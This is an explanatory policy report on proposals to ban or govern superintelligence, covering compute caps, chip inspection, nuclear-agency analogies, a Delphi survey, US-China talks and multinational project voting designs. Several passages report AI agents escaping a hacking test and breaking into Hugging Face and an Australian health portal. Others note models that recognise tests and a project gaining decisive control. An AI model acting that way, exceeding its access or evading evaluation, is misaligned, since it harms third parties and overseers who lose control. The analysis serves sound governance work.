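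The bill is unlikely to become law. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Ministers were considering narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Parliament scheduled the second reading for 13 November, but according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the bill was unlikely to get much further without government support.

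### Aguirre's plan

Aguirre wants to prohibit AI systems that combine three properties: autonomy (pursuing goals without much supervision), generality (doing many kinds of work) and intelligence (doing that work very well). He thinks people can control systems with one or two of these properties, but that a system with a high degree of all three could replace people.

AlphaFold is highly intelligent in this sense but neither general nor autonomous. A self-driving car is autonomous but can do only one job. A chatbot that only answers questions can be general and intelligent while leaving the decisions to its user. When Astra runs as an agent, it scores high on intelligence, generality and autonomy, so Aguirre's strictest rules would apply to it.

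Those rules begin with liability. Normally a victim has to prove that a company was careless. Under strict liability, Hugging Face would only have had to show that OpenAI's agents caused the damage, and it would not have mattered what the staff on call should have done on 27 June. Developers of weaker or narrower systems would get a safe harbour, where the ordinary negligence rules would still apply. A company could therefore cut its legal risk by leaving out one of the three properties. This incentive is clever because it rewards companies for building useful tools without requiring legislators to guess which tools those will be.

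Autonomy is the weak point of Aguirre's plan, because a customer can turn a chatbot into an agent by connecting it to tools and running it in a loop. A developer could sell the model within the safe harbour and leave that step to others. To prevent this, the plan would need to make developers responsible for modifications they can foresee.

No company could pay for the deaths of a large part of humanity, so Aguirre adds two caps on computing power. They would prohibit training a model with more than 10^27 FLOP or running one at more than 10^20 FLOP per second. An H100, a common Nvidia AI chip, performs at most about 10^15 operations per second, so the second cap equals about 100,000 of these chips at full speed. Together, they would reach the training cap in about 116 days. The cap on running matters because a developer can also get better results from an existing model by letting it reason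 for longer or by running many copies together.

The training cap is ten times the threshold in the American state laws and would let the companies train at least one more generation of models. Whether that is a sensible compromise or far too generous depends on how close one thinks superintelligence is.

### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's governance team thinks 10^27 is much too high. In November 2025 it published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft treaty, had already borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, but MIRI's is much more detailed. The team describes the numbers in its draft as best guesses and expects that governments would divide the contents among several agreements.

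A related version of the treaty accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) quotes that version's first article, under which states may neither build superintelligence nor permit activities that "materially advance" towards it. The article's reason for the second prohibition is that nobody knows how much more progress would produce superintelligence.

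The proposed treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 FLOP and these limits would be monitored, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The general cap is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. A developer could still train a model with 40 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^12) = 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The largest Chinese models of October 2026 used about twenty times the cap. People could keep using existing models, including those trained above the cap.

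**Chips.** Owners of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to register it and move the chips to a facility that inspectors can monitor. At a realistic 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so a laboratory below the limit could not quickly exceed the training cap. Inspectors would also monitor chip factories to keep the register complete.

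The treaty restricts research that would make superintelligence easier to build or cheating easier to hide, including work on more efficient training algorithms and on ways to spread one training run over many distant computers. This restriction is the most intrusive part of the treaty because it applies to ideas and the people who have them. States would need to know who the leading researchers are and what they are working on.

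A member state that suspected cheating could demand an inspection at short notice. If any state, including one that had never signed, continued with forbidden work, members could impose sanctions and, in extreme cases, sabotage or attack its facilities. Enforcement against non-signatories makes the treaty very different from an ordinary arms-control agreement, which places no obligations on countries that don't join.

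### How a compute cap erodes

The restrictions on research exist because a cap expressed in FLOP loses its value as algorithms improve. If developers need g times less compute each year for the same capability, then after t years a cap of C allows them to train a model that would once have required

C × g^t

A common estimate of g for language models is about 3. After three years, 10^24 FLOP would achieve what had once taken 27 times as much, or 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. If g were 6, the factor would be 216 and the equivalent 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP, above the American threshold for a frontier model. The registration limit also becomes less effective over time. The last two columns below show how long 16 unregistered H100s would need to train a model that took 10^24 FLOP when the treaty began.

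| Years after the start | Worth of the cap, 3-fold a year | Worth of the cap, 6-fold a year | Days on 16 H100s, 3-fold | Days on 16 H100s, 6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 1,830 | 1,830 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 | 610 | 305 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 203 | 51 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 68 | 8 |

To hold capability constant for three years, the treaty's members would have to lower the cap to 3.7 × 10^22 at the slower rate and to 4.6 × 10^21 at the faster one, which is less than half the level below which the treaty leaves training unrestricted. They would have to regulate smaller and smaller computers, which are harder to find and have more legitimate uses.

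The calculation probably overstates the problem for a treaty that worked. Many algorithmic improvements come from large experiments at AI companies, which the treaty would stop, and some pay off only in large models. But people would still have existing models, which might make the problem worse. METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, and a government that secretly used such models to develop better algorithms might need very little training compute to do it. The power to lower the cap quickly therefore seems essential, but states would be reluctant to give it to anyone else.

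### What inspectors can and can't see

Advanced chips are well suited to monitoring because few companies can make them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most leading AI chips. Inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory, track it to a registered data centre and return to check that it was still there.

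Inspectors would also have to know what the chips were doing. Power use shows roughly how hard a data centre is working. To check a declared training run, inspectors could require the operator to save copies of the model at intervals. They could then repeat a short stretch of the training and see whether they got the same result. This way they could catch a false record without repeating the whole run.

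Training is harder to distinguish from ordinary use. In reinforcement learning, a model produces huge numbers of answers and learns from the best ones, so most of the computation looks the same as serving customers. Inspectors could look for the regular updates to the model, but an operator might update the model less often or disguise the updates.

Chips sold before the treaty are the largest gap. Suppose inspectors had to account for 10 million chips as powerful as an H100 and missed one in a thousand. The missing 10,000 could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in three days, or one of 10^26 in about ten months. The low cap gives inspectors a useful margin, because a violator who only just exceeded it would still be far behind the 2026 frontier. But if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after three years the same chips could match the 10^26 run in 11 days.

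Counting chips would not reveal a researcher's ideas or a stolen copy of a model's weights, so the treaty also provides for inspections of research. Evidence for these would come mostly from interviews and whistleblowers.

### Objections to a ban

Critics can fairly object that the definitions are vague. In the United States this is a legal problem as well as a practical one, because courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. Supporters can reply that "reasonable care" is vague too, and that regulators can add precise tests later. That reply is adequate for fines but weaker for 20 years in prison. A compute cap gives developers fair warning because they know the figure before they start. ControlAI's draft addresses honest mistakes by requiring rules that protect people who took the prescribed precautions and then report an accident. Legislators could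 combine the two approaches, with prison for developers who knowingly exceed a cap and an order to stop for those whose model turns out to be more capable than anyone predicted.

Rivals who don't join are a more serious difficulty. The Sanders–Casar bill would stop American companies at once but only direct the government to seek agreements with other countries. Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory pause at home without such an agreement. Miotti replies that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten every country, so an American ban must come with a policy to prevent and deter its development abroad. This disagreement depends largely on whether anyone could control such a system. If nobody could, Miotti is right about the threat. If the first country to build one could control it, that country would gain an enormous advantage,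 as Trump appears to believe when he says that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

MIRI's approach is a better answer because its restrictions would bind both the United States and China, but it is much harder to achieve. Representative Ro Khanna has asked for a more modest agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards, which would at least build some of the experience a treaty would need.

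A ban also gives the state a lot of power. Under ControlAI's draft, the Home Secretary could order a developer to stop using its computers for six months even if it had broken no rule, and could renew the order for as long as the risk continued. The draft contains no special right of appeal, so the developer would have to seek judicial review. Officials might use such powers against a company they disliked, and the Fable episode shows why a company might worry about that. A government could also forbid superintelligence to everyone else and build it in secret, though ControlAI's draft binds the Crown, so its ban covers British government departments and the armed forces. Supporters add, correctly, that without a ban a few company executives would hold the power, but that leaves open the question of who would inspect a military laboratory.

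A narrower ban would sacrifice fewer of AI's benefits. Miotti says that AI for defence, science and the economy would continue, and AlphaFold shows how much a narrow system can do. But researchers also use general models, for example to write code and work on proofs, and MIRI's cap would stop companies from training larger ones.

People who agree about the benefits of superintelligence can still disagree completely about a ban because they estimate the risk differently. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to Mondaq. If a ban reduced a 10% risk by a tenth, to 9%, it would save about 82 million of the world's 8.2 billion people in expectation. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent one in twenty of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 3 million more deaths,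 so the ban would save more lives than it lost if the delay were shorter than about 27 years. For someone who put the risk at 0.1%, the same calculation gives a limit of about three months. The calculation is rough, because nobody can measure these probabilities, and it leaves out future generations, although counting them would favour caution.

Others doubt that superintelligence is near. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* reconstructs Yudkowsky and Soares's argument and finds that it assumes present techniques can reach superintelligence without hitting a barrier. Yann LeCun, for one, would reject that assumption. The paper adds that their book argues much less fully that a treaty is the best remedy and should be enacted now.

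If the doubters are right, a ban on superintelligence itself would burden almost nobody, because nobody could break it. The pause and the compute caps would still be a considerable burden, since they restrict systems that people can build today. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar but told Roll Call that he wanted "a more measured approach". One such approach would be to register chips and train inspectors now, and leave the caps for later. That would cost little if superintelligence is decades away, and governments that waited until it was close to start counting chips would have many more to find.

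## Proposals for an international AI agency

Registered chips and trained inspectors would be just as useful to an agency that allowed advanced AI under certain conditions. *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), by OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, calls for such an agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons.

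"Governance of superintelligence" (2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, calls it conceivable that AI will exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. It proposes an international authority over every project above some threshold of capability or computing power. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and limit deployment. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would need no licence, and each country would still decide what an AI may say. Companies could start by adopting parts of the regime voluntarily, and individual countries could then make those parts law.

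They also suggested that the leading developers agree, with the agency's backing, to limit how fast capability grows each year. There is no agreed measure of capability, so the limit might have to apply to training compute. If the agency allowed the compute used in the largest training runs to double each year, instead of growing about fourfold, going from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP would take about 40 months instead of 20.

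Altman and his colleagues rejected a ban because it would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail. The argument also counts against their own plan, since the agency would have to find developers who never declared themselves. This would be easier than enforcing a ban, because a developer who expects to get a licence has less reason to hide. That advantage shrinks as the conditions for a licence get stricter.

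### What the nuclear agency does

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, a country without nuclear weapons promises not to acquire any and declares its nuclear material to the IAEA. Inspectors visit its plants, weigh and sample the material, seal containers and install cameras. They compare what they find with the country's records. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and it aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within a month.

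If a country's nuclear material records contain discrepancies it can't explain, the 35-member board of the International Atomic Energy Agency can report the country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The board reported North Korea in 1993 and Iran in 2006. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The inspectors had reported the problem but could not stop the programme.

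IAEA inspectors also failed to detect a secret nuclear weapons programme that Iraq ran while they were checking the material it had declared. They discovered the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access, but only in countries that accept it.

National regulators, not the IAEA, license nuclear reactors. OpenAI's proposed authority could limit a model's deployment, so it would have more power than the IAEA, on which it is based.

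### Where the comparison holds and fails

The comparison works best for chips, because inspectors can count them. But the number of chips needed for a dangerous model falls as algorithms improve, while the 8-kilogram figure comes from physics and hardly changes.

Material accounting works badly for software. It can detect stolen plutonium because the stock is short, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so the accounts still balance. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Ten H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each could just hold the stolen copy, and MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone keep up to 16 of these chips without registering them.

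Private ownership need not prevent international inspection. Companies own many of the world's nuclear reactors, and their governments require them to admit inspectors. AI companies have more to lose from inspection, because an inspector who reads their code and training methods learns things that competitors would pay for. Anthropic's redactions in the METR review show that it takes this risk seriously even with a reviewer it invited.

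The bigger difference is that an AI agency would have to inspect the most powerful countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and doesn't require them to accept the inspections it imposes on its other members. An AI agency that exempted the countries leading in AI would have very little to inspect. The same five countries can veto sanctions in the Security Council, so if the agency reported the United States or China to it, that country could block any sanctions.

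An international AI agency could also take too long to set up. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in December 1953, it opened in 1957, and the treaty behind most of its inspections took effect in March 1970. At that pace, an AI agency proposed in May 2023 would get comparable powers in 2039, but OpenAI thought AI might overtake experts by 2033.

### The Millennium Project's survey

The Millennium Project, a worldwide network of futurists, has tried to work out what rules an AGI agency would need. It first put 22 questions to 55 specialists from the United States, China, the EU, Russia, Britain and Canada. For the next phase it also recruited politicians, lawyers, diplomats and ethicists through its local groups, called Nodes, and its other contacts.

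The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) gives the results of this second phase. It was a Delphi survey, in which participants can read each other's comments and revise their own answers. Between 15 November and 31 December 2023, 338 people from 65 countries signed in, and 229 answered at least one question. The document also says that 113 answered none, which would leave 225.

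Most of the questions were based on a model in which a UN agency certifies national licensing systems for civilian AGI. A Canadian developer, for example, would apply to a Canadian regulator, and the UN agency would check whether that regulator's procedures were good enough. This is easier for a government to accept than a foreign official who can refuse to license its companies' systems. The model does not cover military systems, and one participant asked how a civilian agency could control what armies do.

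Participants scored 41 possible rules out of ten. The table gives the share who awarded some of them a nine or a ten.

| Proposed rule | Nine or ten |
|---|---|
| An AGI cannot disable the off-switch that people control | 75% |
| An AGI must identify itself as AI | 74% |
| The developer must prove safety before it gets a licence | 57% |
| Authorised outsiders may make unannounced inspections | 47% |
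| The UN agency may examine an AGI's code at random | 40% |
| Officials may cut off chips and electricity to serious repeat offenders | 38% |
| The agency should learn from the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties | 28% |

Participants agreed much more about how an AGI should behave than about who may enforce that behavior. The comments suggest that many doubted enforcement was possible, which is different from opposing it. One wrote that the UN could not intercept chips without a large expansion of international policing. Another suggested offering early access to the best chips to developers who volunteer for monitoring, since compulsory registration would drive some projects underground.

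High scores don't prove that a rule is good. Six in ten participants gave top marks to Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, but another participant pointed out that the laws are a plot device from fiction and that Asimov himself repeatedly showed how they fail.

The survey also asked how effective five models of global governance would be. The percentages below are calculated from the counts in the document. The document's own figures for the first two models are one percentage point higher because it adds rounded numbers.

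| Model | High or very high | 50/50 | Low or very low | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A body of governments, companies and others that uses narrow AI systems to monitor AGI | 50% | 30% | 20% | 179 |
| A UN AGI agency that shares some work with existing UN bodies and the World Trade Organization | 46% | 29% | 24% | 184 |
| Decentralised AGI that nobody owns | 45% | 30% | 25% | 187 |
| The most powerful chips in a few internationally supervised centres, with equal access for treaty members | 42% | 23% | 36% | 180 |
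| A UN agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI | 41% | 33% | 26% | 190 |

No model persuaded much more than half of the raters. Decentralised AGI, which has no central authority, did almost as well as a UN agency. The chip centres divided people most. They would benefit poorer countries, but critics warned that they would take away developers' profits and create an enormous target for hackers.

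The ranking means little. Even a random sample of 180 people would have a margin of error of about seven points either way on each figure, and only nine points separate the first model from the last. This sample was not random, because the organisers recruited through their own network and people chose whether to answer. A panel like this can collect options and bring out objections that a drafter might miss, but it can't show which model would work, because nobody has tried any of them on AGI.

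The winning model has a difficulty in the post-AGI phase. Narrow systems can watch many AGIs at once, which no human staff could do. But one participant doubted that a narrow system could tell when an AGI had broken an ethical rule, rather than exceeded a numerical limit an engineer had set in advance.

### What the United Nations has

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025, neither with inspection powers. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who summarise the evidence without telling governments what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where governments and others exchange views. The Assembly planned the Dialogue's first meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

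According to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, the panel warned on 21 September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, that safeguards were "unravelling". The same day, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI. Heads of state also issued a joint statement that month, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, was among the leaders who pressed for stronger controls, but the United States, China and India did not join the Finnish-led effort.

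The next day the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing" of AI, and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. On 23 September Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. These requests were much more modest than Altman's proposal three years earlier for an agency with powers to inspect and restrict.

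China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would probably be based in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang called for it in July 2025, and Xi Jinping promoted it at that autumn's Asia-Pacific summit. The Chinese government presents it as a way to coordinate rules and share the technology with developing countries. This appeals to governments with few chips and no frontier laboratory, and an agency that only inspects can't offer them anything comparable. But inspection was not a prominent part of the plan, and other countries would hesitate to entrust it to a body based in China, one of the two countries it would most need to inspect.

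### Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments have meanwhile begun to discuss AI directly. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led a first exchange in September, as part of their trade negotiations. They agreed to set up a formal dialogue and an emergency line for AI incidents, according to the Hong Kong site Now Finance. Bessent hoped the two countries could agree on the main risks, including runaway AI agents and hackers who don't work for any government.

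Trump and Xi confirmed the plan in Washington later that month. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the Americans wrote "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI". The difference probably matters little for now, since the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, but in a binding agreement one government could claim that a duty covered only superintelligent systems.

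The White House promised another exchange by November. Bessent said on 10 November that it would cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep human judgement in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The two governments then set the meeting for 27 November, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. It is unclear whether the meeting took place.

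Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) relays the Chinese version, in which Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

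The most specific result, which Bessent announced after the talks, was the two presidents' agreement that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and they still have to decide how much human involvement is enough. Monitoring would be hard even with goodwill, because a drone that waits for an officer's approval can look the same from outside as one that doesn't.

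#### What an incident line would need

The emergency line is the most practical part of the plan, but it depends on arrangements that don't exist yet. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge says both countries would first have to make their large AI companies report serious incidents domestically. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and employ technical staff to handle the warnings. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the line to cover incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

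OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, but OpenAI did not connect them to the attack until 20 July, and no federal law required it to tell anyone. If the target had been a Chinese company, officials in Beijing might have spent those nine days investigating what looked like an American attack while officials in Washington truthfully denied knowing about it, even with a working hotline between the two governments.

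A call would help only if the other side believed it. A government that had ordered an attack could falsely blame a runaway agent, so a government telling the truth would have to supply evidence, perhaps including logs that show how its companies' systems work. Triolo expects that whether the line lasts will depend on how well both governments protect such information.

Expectations for the wider dialogue are low. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips. An international chip register would be hard to negotiate in these conditions, because Chinese officials would have reason to fear that Washington would use it to find more chips to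 block.

### Three possible mandates

An international agency could assess the science, set common standards, or license and inspect developers. Each role has a precedent outside AI, and the three require very different commitments from states.

| Mandate | Precedent | What states must provide | Use in the July break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Experts, money and some access to company data | Explain afterwards how the agents got out |
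| Common standards | The International Civil Aviation Organization | National regulators that apply the standards | Set rules for isolating hacking tests |
| Licensing with inspection | The IAEA, with added powers | Entry to laboratories, trade secrets and the power to stop work | Halt the test in May or June, if inspectors had heard of the warnings |

**Scientific assessment** requires the least from governments, and the UN panel already does it. It works without any particular country's agreement, as long as good researchers take part. But the panel can't demand data from companies, so it may know less than METR learned in Anthropic's offices. An annual report would also be slow for this subject, given how quickly Claude's share of Anthropic's research grew during 2026.

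**Common standards** need working regulators. One participant in the Millennium Project's survey recommended aviation's system for AGI. Each country certifies its own aircraft and airlines, and the international organisation audits how well it does this. The United States can refuse new routes to airlines from a country whose supervision falls short, which penalises the government for neglecting safety without forcing it to admit inspectors.

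Aviation regulators know what makes an aircraft safe, though, and AI regulators have no comparable knowledge about AI. They could already agree on how to isolate a model during a hacking test or what an incident report must contain, but they couldn't yet write a standard for a safe superintelligence. A premature standard might give developers a certificate that is no evidence of safety.

OpenAI proposed **licensing with inspection**, the only one of these jobs that could stop a dangerous project. Governments would have to let foreign officials into their most valuable laboratories and accept a refusal that might lose them their lead. They would also have to agree on who votes on a licence. Giving every member one vote could let countries with no AI industry block an American model, while giving the leading AI countries a veto could let them license their own projects.

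Licensing also requires inspectors who can judge applications. They may be able to do so for the next generation of models, but they would face the same problem as the EU's AI Office once a model could recognise a test. An agency could refuse a licence whenever its staff could not judge the risk, though this rule might amount to a ban on superintelligence.

### Starting without the two powers

The usual objection is that no agency can work without the United States and China. American and Chinese companies build almost all of the most capable models, so inspectors from 22 other countries would have few of them to inspect at home. Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Some of the Millennium Project's participants objected more broadly, pointing to the UN's record on nuclear proliferation, landmines and greenhouse gases.

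The history of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty mostly supports the objection. It took effect without France and China, which joined only in 1992, so universal membership is not necessary. But the United States and the Soviet Union, which had nearly all the weapons, were members from the start.

The treaty banning landmines is a better precedent for a coalition. It began in 1997 without the United States, Russia or China, but more than 160 countries joined, and they destroyed over 50 million stockpiled mines. Such a coalition can still lose members. Finland left the treaty in January 2026 because it feared Russia, which had never signed. A Finnish government that wants to restrain AI could face the same choice if a hostile neighbour kept developing it.

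A coalition's main leverage over AI companies is its market. Aguirre wants every country to shut out companies that can't meet basic safety requirements. The EU already makes American developers follow its rules if they sell there, and a larger group of countries could do the same with a shared licence. Suppose a company earns $6 billion a year in the coalition's countries, and an inspection would cause a one-month delay to a new model that would bring in $10 billion a year. The delay would cost about $800 million, but refusing the inspection would cost the company its $6 billion a year, so it would do better to let the inspectors in.

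If the inspectors want the company to stop using a model for its own research, however, the company might decide that its lead over competitors is worth more than $6 billion. It could also keep the model at home and sell nothing based on it abroad, leaving the coalition with nothing to withhold. The American government might also retaliate.

The objection therefore seems right about licensing and largely wrong about the other two jobs. The UN panel can work without Trump's approval. A coalition could also agree on containment rules and a common form for incident reports, and its members already have incidents to report. VOA reports, for example, that Australia found an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If the United States and China ever wanted something stronger than an emergency line, they could adopt rules that other countries had already tried. They would still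 have to agree to inspections or build the most advanced systems together in an international project.

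## Who would build and control the first superintelligence

Inspections and a promise to build superintelligence jointly would not settle who has final authority over it. If one project built it well before everyone else, the project's owners and voting rules could matter more than any law that applied to it. Some researchers therefore focus on how the project itself should be governed.

### How a project could become a world government

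Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, argues that the first project to build AGI might become a world government without anyone planning it. The argument relies on these premises:

- Developers can align an AGI, which means making it reliably pursue the aims they choose.
- By default the project's governing board chooses those aims and settles unclear cases. It therefore controls the AGI and the systems that the AGI goes on to build.
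- An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems quickly build much better ones, turns the AGI into a superintelligence. The project then has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else.
- Nobody stops the project in time.

The board could give its power back, for example by handing the model's weights to political leaders, but that would be its own choice. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest that such a project might automate more than 99% of the economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building a superintelligence. They admit that this is speculative.

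They also assume that alignment works. If it doesn't, the AI itself is the danger, and who sits on the board hardly matters. The premise about who chooses the aims is close to current practice, since companies already write the documents that set out how their models should behave. The argument depends mostly on the size of the lead, which in turn depends on how fast the intelligence explosion is, how long it lasts and how far the project can go without outside suppliers.

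A six-month lead gives a developer a much larger advantage when algorithms improve faster. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the leader can do 1.7 times as much as a rival with the same chips. MacAskill elsewhere imagines an explosion in which algorithms become 100,000 times as efficient within a year, and the leader could then do about 316 times as much. If progress later levels off, a rival with similar methods and chips would reach the leader's level six months after the leader did, unless the leader had used that time to stop the rival.

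*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives several reasons to doubt that anyone would get such a lead. There may be no single step at which AI suddenly defeats the previous generation, so a country might have to be 15 steps ahead instead of one. A rival could sabotage the leader or steal its model weights, since AI companies can't yet keep out a determined state. A very fast intelligence explosion would also make people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no government would have the advantage.

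These objections make a decisive lead less likely but don't rule it out. A thief still needs chips and skilled staff to use stolen weights, and AI might improve a company's defences as well as an attacker's tools. The progress METR measured at Anthropic, 1.9 times its earlier pace, is far from an explosion on MacAskill's scale. But if progress became much faster, the leader could gain a great deal in a few months, and governments would have very little time to set up a better owner.

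#### Why the authors lean towards several governments

According to Forethought, a private company is the least likely developer of superintelligence to become a world government, because its own government has an army and can take the company over. A national project has no higher authority above it, so other countries could only threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment. A coalition that included the chipmaking countries would be even harder to restrain.

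MacAskill and Hadshar lean towards a project run by several governments rather than by a private company, partly because they expect the national government to intervene in a private project anyway, in a hurry and without its allies. Company boards were not designed to hold political power, and a chief executive might outwit or ignore the board. If several governments were in charge and one became authoritarian, the others could resist. They hold these views weakly, and claim only that the world-government scenario makes a multi-government project more attractive than it would otherwise be. Such a project would probably rule the world better than a company would, but it would also make it more likely that a single project ends up ruling the world.

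They would limit control to a coalition of democracies, since the United States would probably refuse to share power with everyone. They also argue that going from one ruler to 100 million voters increases the number of people represented 100-million-fold, while going from hundreds of millions to 8 billion increases it only about tenfold. By that measure, enlarging a dictatorship from one person to ten would be as great a gain as extending the vote from 800 million people to 8 billion. The measure may partly reflect the variety of moral views among those in charge, but it is a poor guide to fairness for the billions left out.

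### Four designs

| Design | Owner | Votes | Access to the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies under public rules | Founders and investors | Shareholders and the board | Staff first, then customers | Regulators and competitors |
| One national project | One state | Its government | Whoever that government chooses | The country's courts and legislature |
| Multinational project, as in Forethought's version | Member states and investors | States, in proportion to their shares | Members, with restricted access for cooperative non-members | Large majorities, split weights, kill switches |
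| Open global investment | Shareholders all over the world | Shareholders, with more votes for some classes | Customers, within the host country's rules | Property law, regulators, data centres in several countries |

Competition limits what any one private company can do, but it also puts a company that pauses to test its model at a disadvantage. A single national project, modelled on the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb, would have public money and military security. An advisory commission to the US Congress has suggested such a project for superintelligence. The secrecy that keeps spies out can also keep elected officials uninformed. Harry Truman, then vice-president, was not told about the Manhattan Project until President Roosevelt had died.

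CERN, the European physics laboratory, is one of two common models for multinational projects. It gives each member state one vote and employs scientists from many countries. That openness does little harm in particle physics, but a spy at a "CERN for AI" could steal the weights of a dangerous model.

Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, had a more commercial design. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States and a small group of allies founded it in 1964, only two years after Congress passed the law that began the process. The US started with 60.1% of the votes, but important decisions needed another 12.5% from other members. For some of these decisions, the additional share required fell to 8.5% after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5%, so the European members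 could delay those decisions but not block them permanently.

The allies accepted American control because the agreement was temporary. A permanent one took effect in 1973 and capped the American vote at 40%. Everyone had expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. If a superintelligence made the American lead grow instead, the US would have much less reason to renegotiate. Forethought's draft treaty for an AGI project requires permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first, but five years could be far too late in a fast intelligence explosion.

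### Dividing the votes

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by MacAskill, applies the Intelsat model to AGI. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which already share intelligence or matter to the chip industry. Members would stop training frontier models for AI research on their own, and the project would hire one or more companies to build AGI. Companies could buy shares in the project but couldn't vote.

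| Holder | Shares | Votes if countries buy all the shares for sale | Votes if companies buy them |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | 52% | 67.5% |
| The eight other founders | 15% | 15% | 19.5% |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | 10% | 13% |
| Buyers of the remaining shares | 23% | 23% | None |

Most decisions need only a simple majority, so the US could make them alone. Major decisions, such as which aims to give the AI and when to release it, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

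If countries bought all the shares for sale, the founders together would have 67% of the votes, just enough for a major decision. Suppose the eight smaller founders held equal stakes of about 1.9% each. If New Zealand alone refused, the other founders would have 65.1% and need support from non-founders. Any four founders could also block a major decision, even with a combined 7.5% of the votes.

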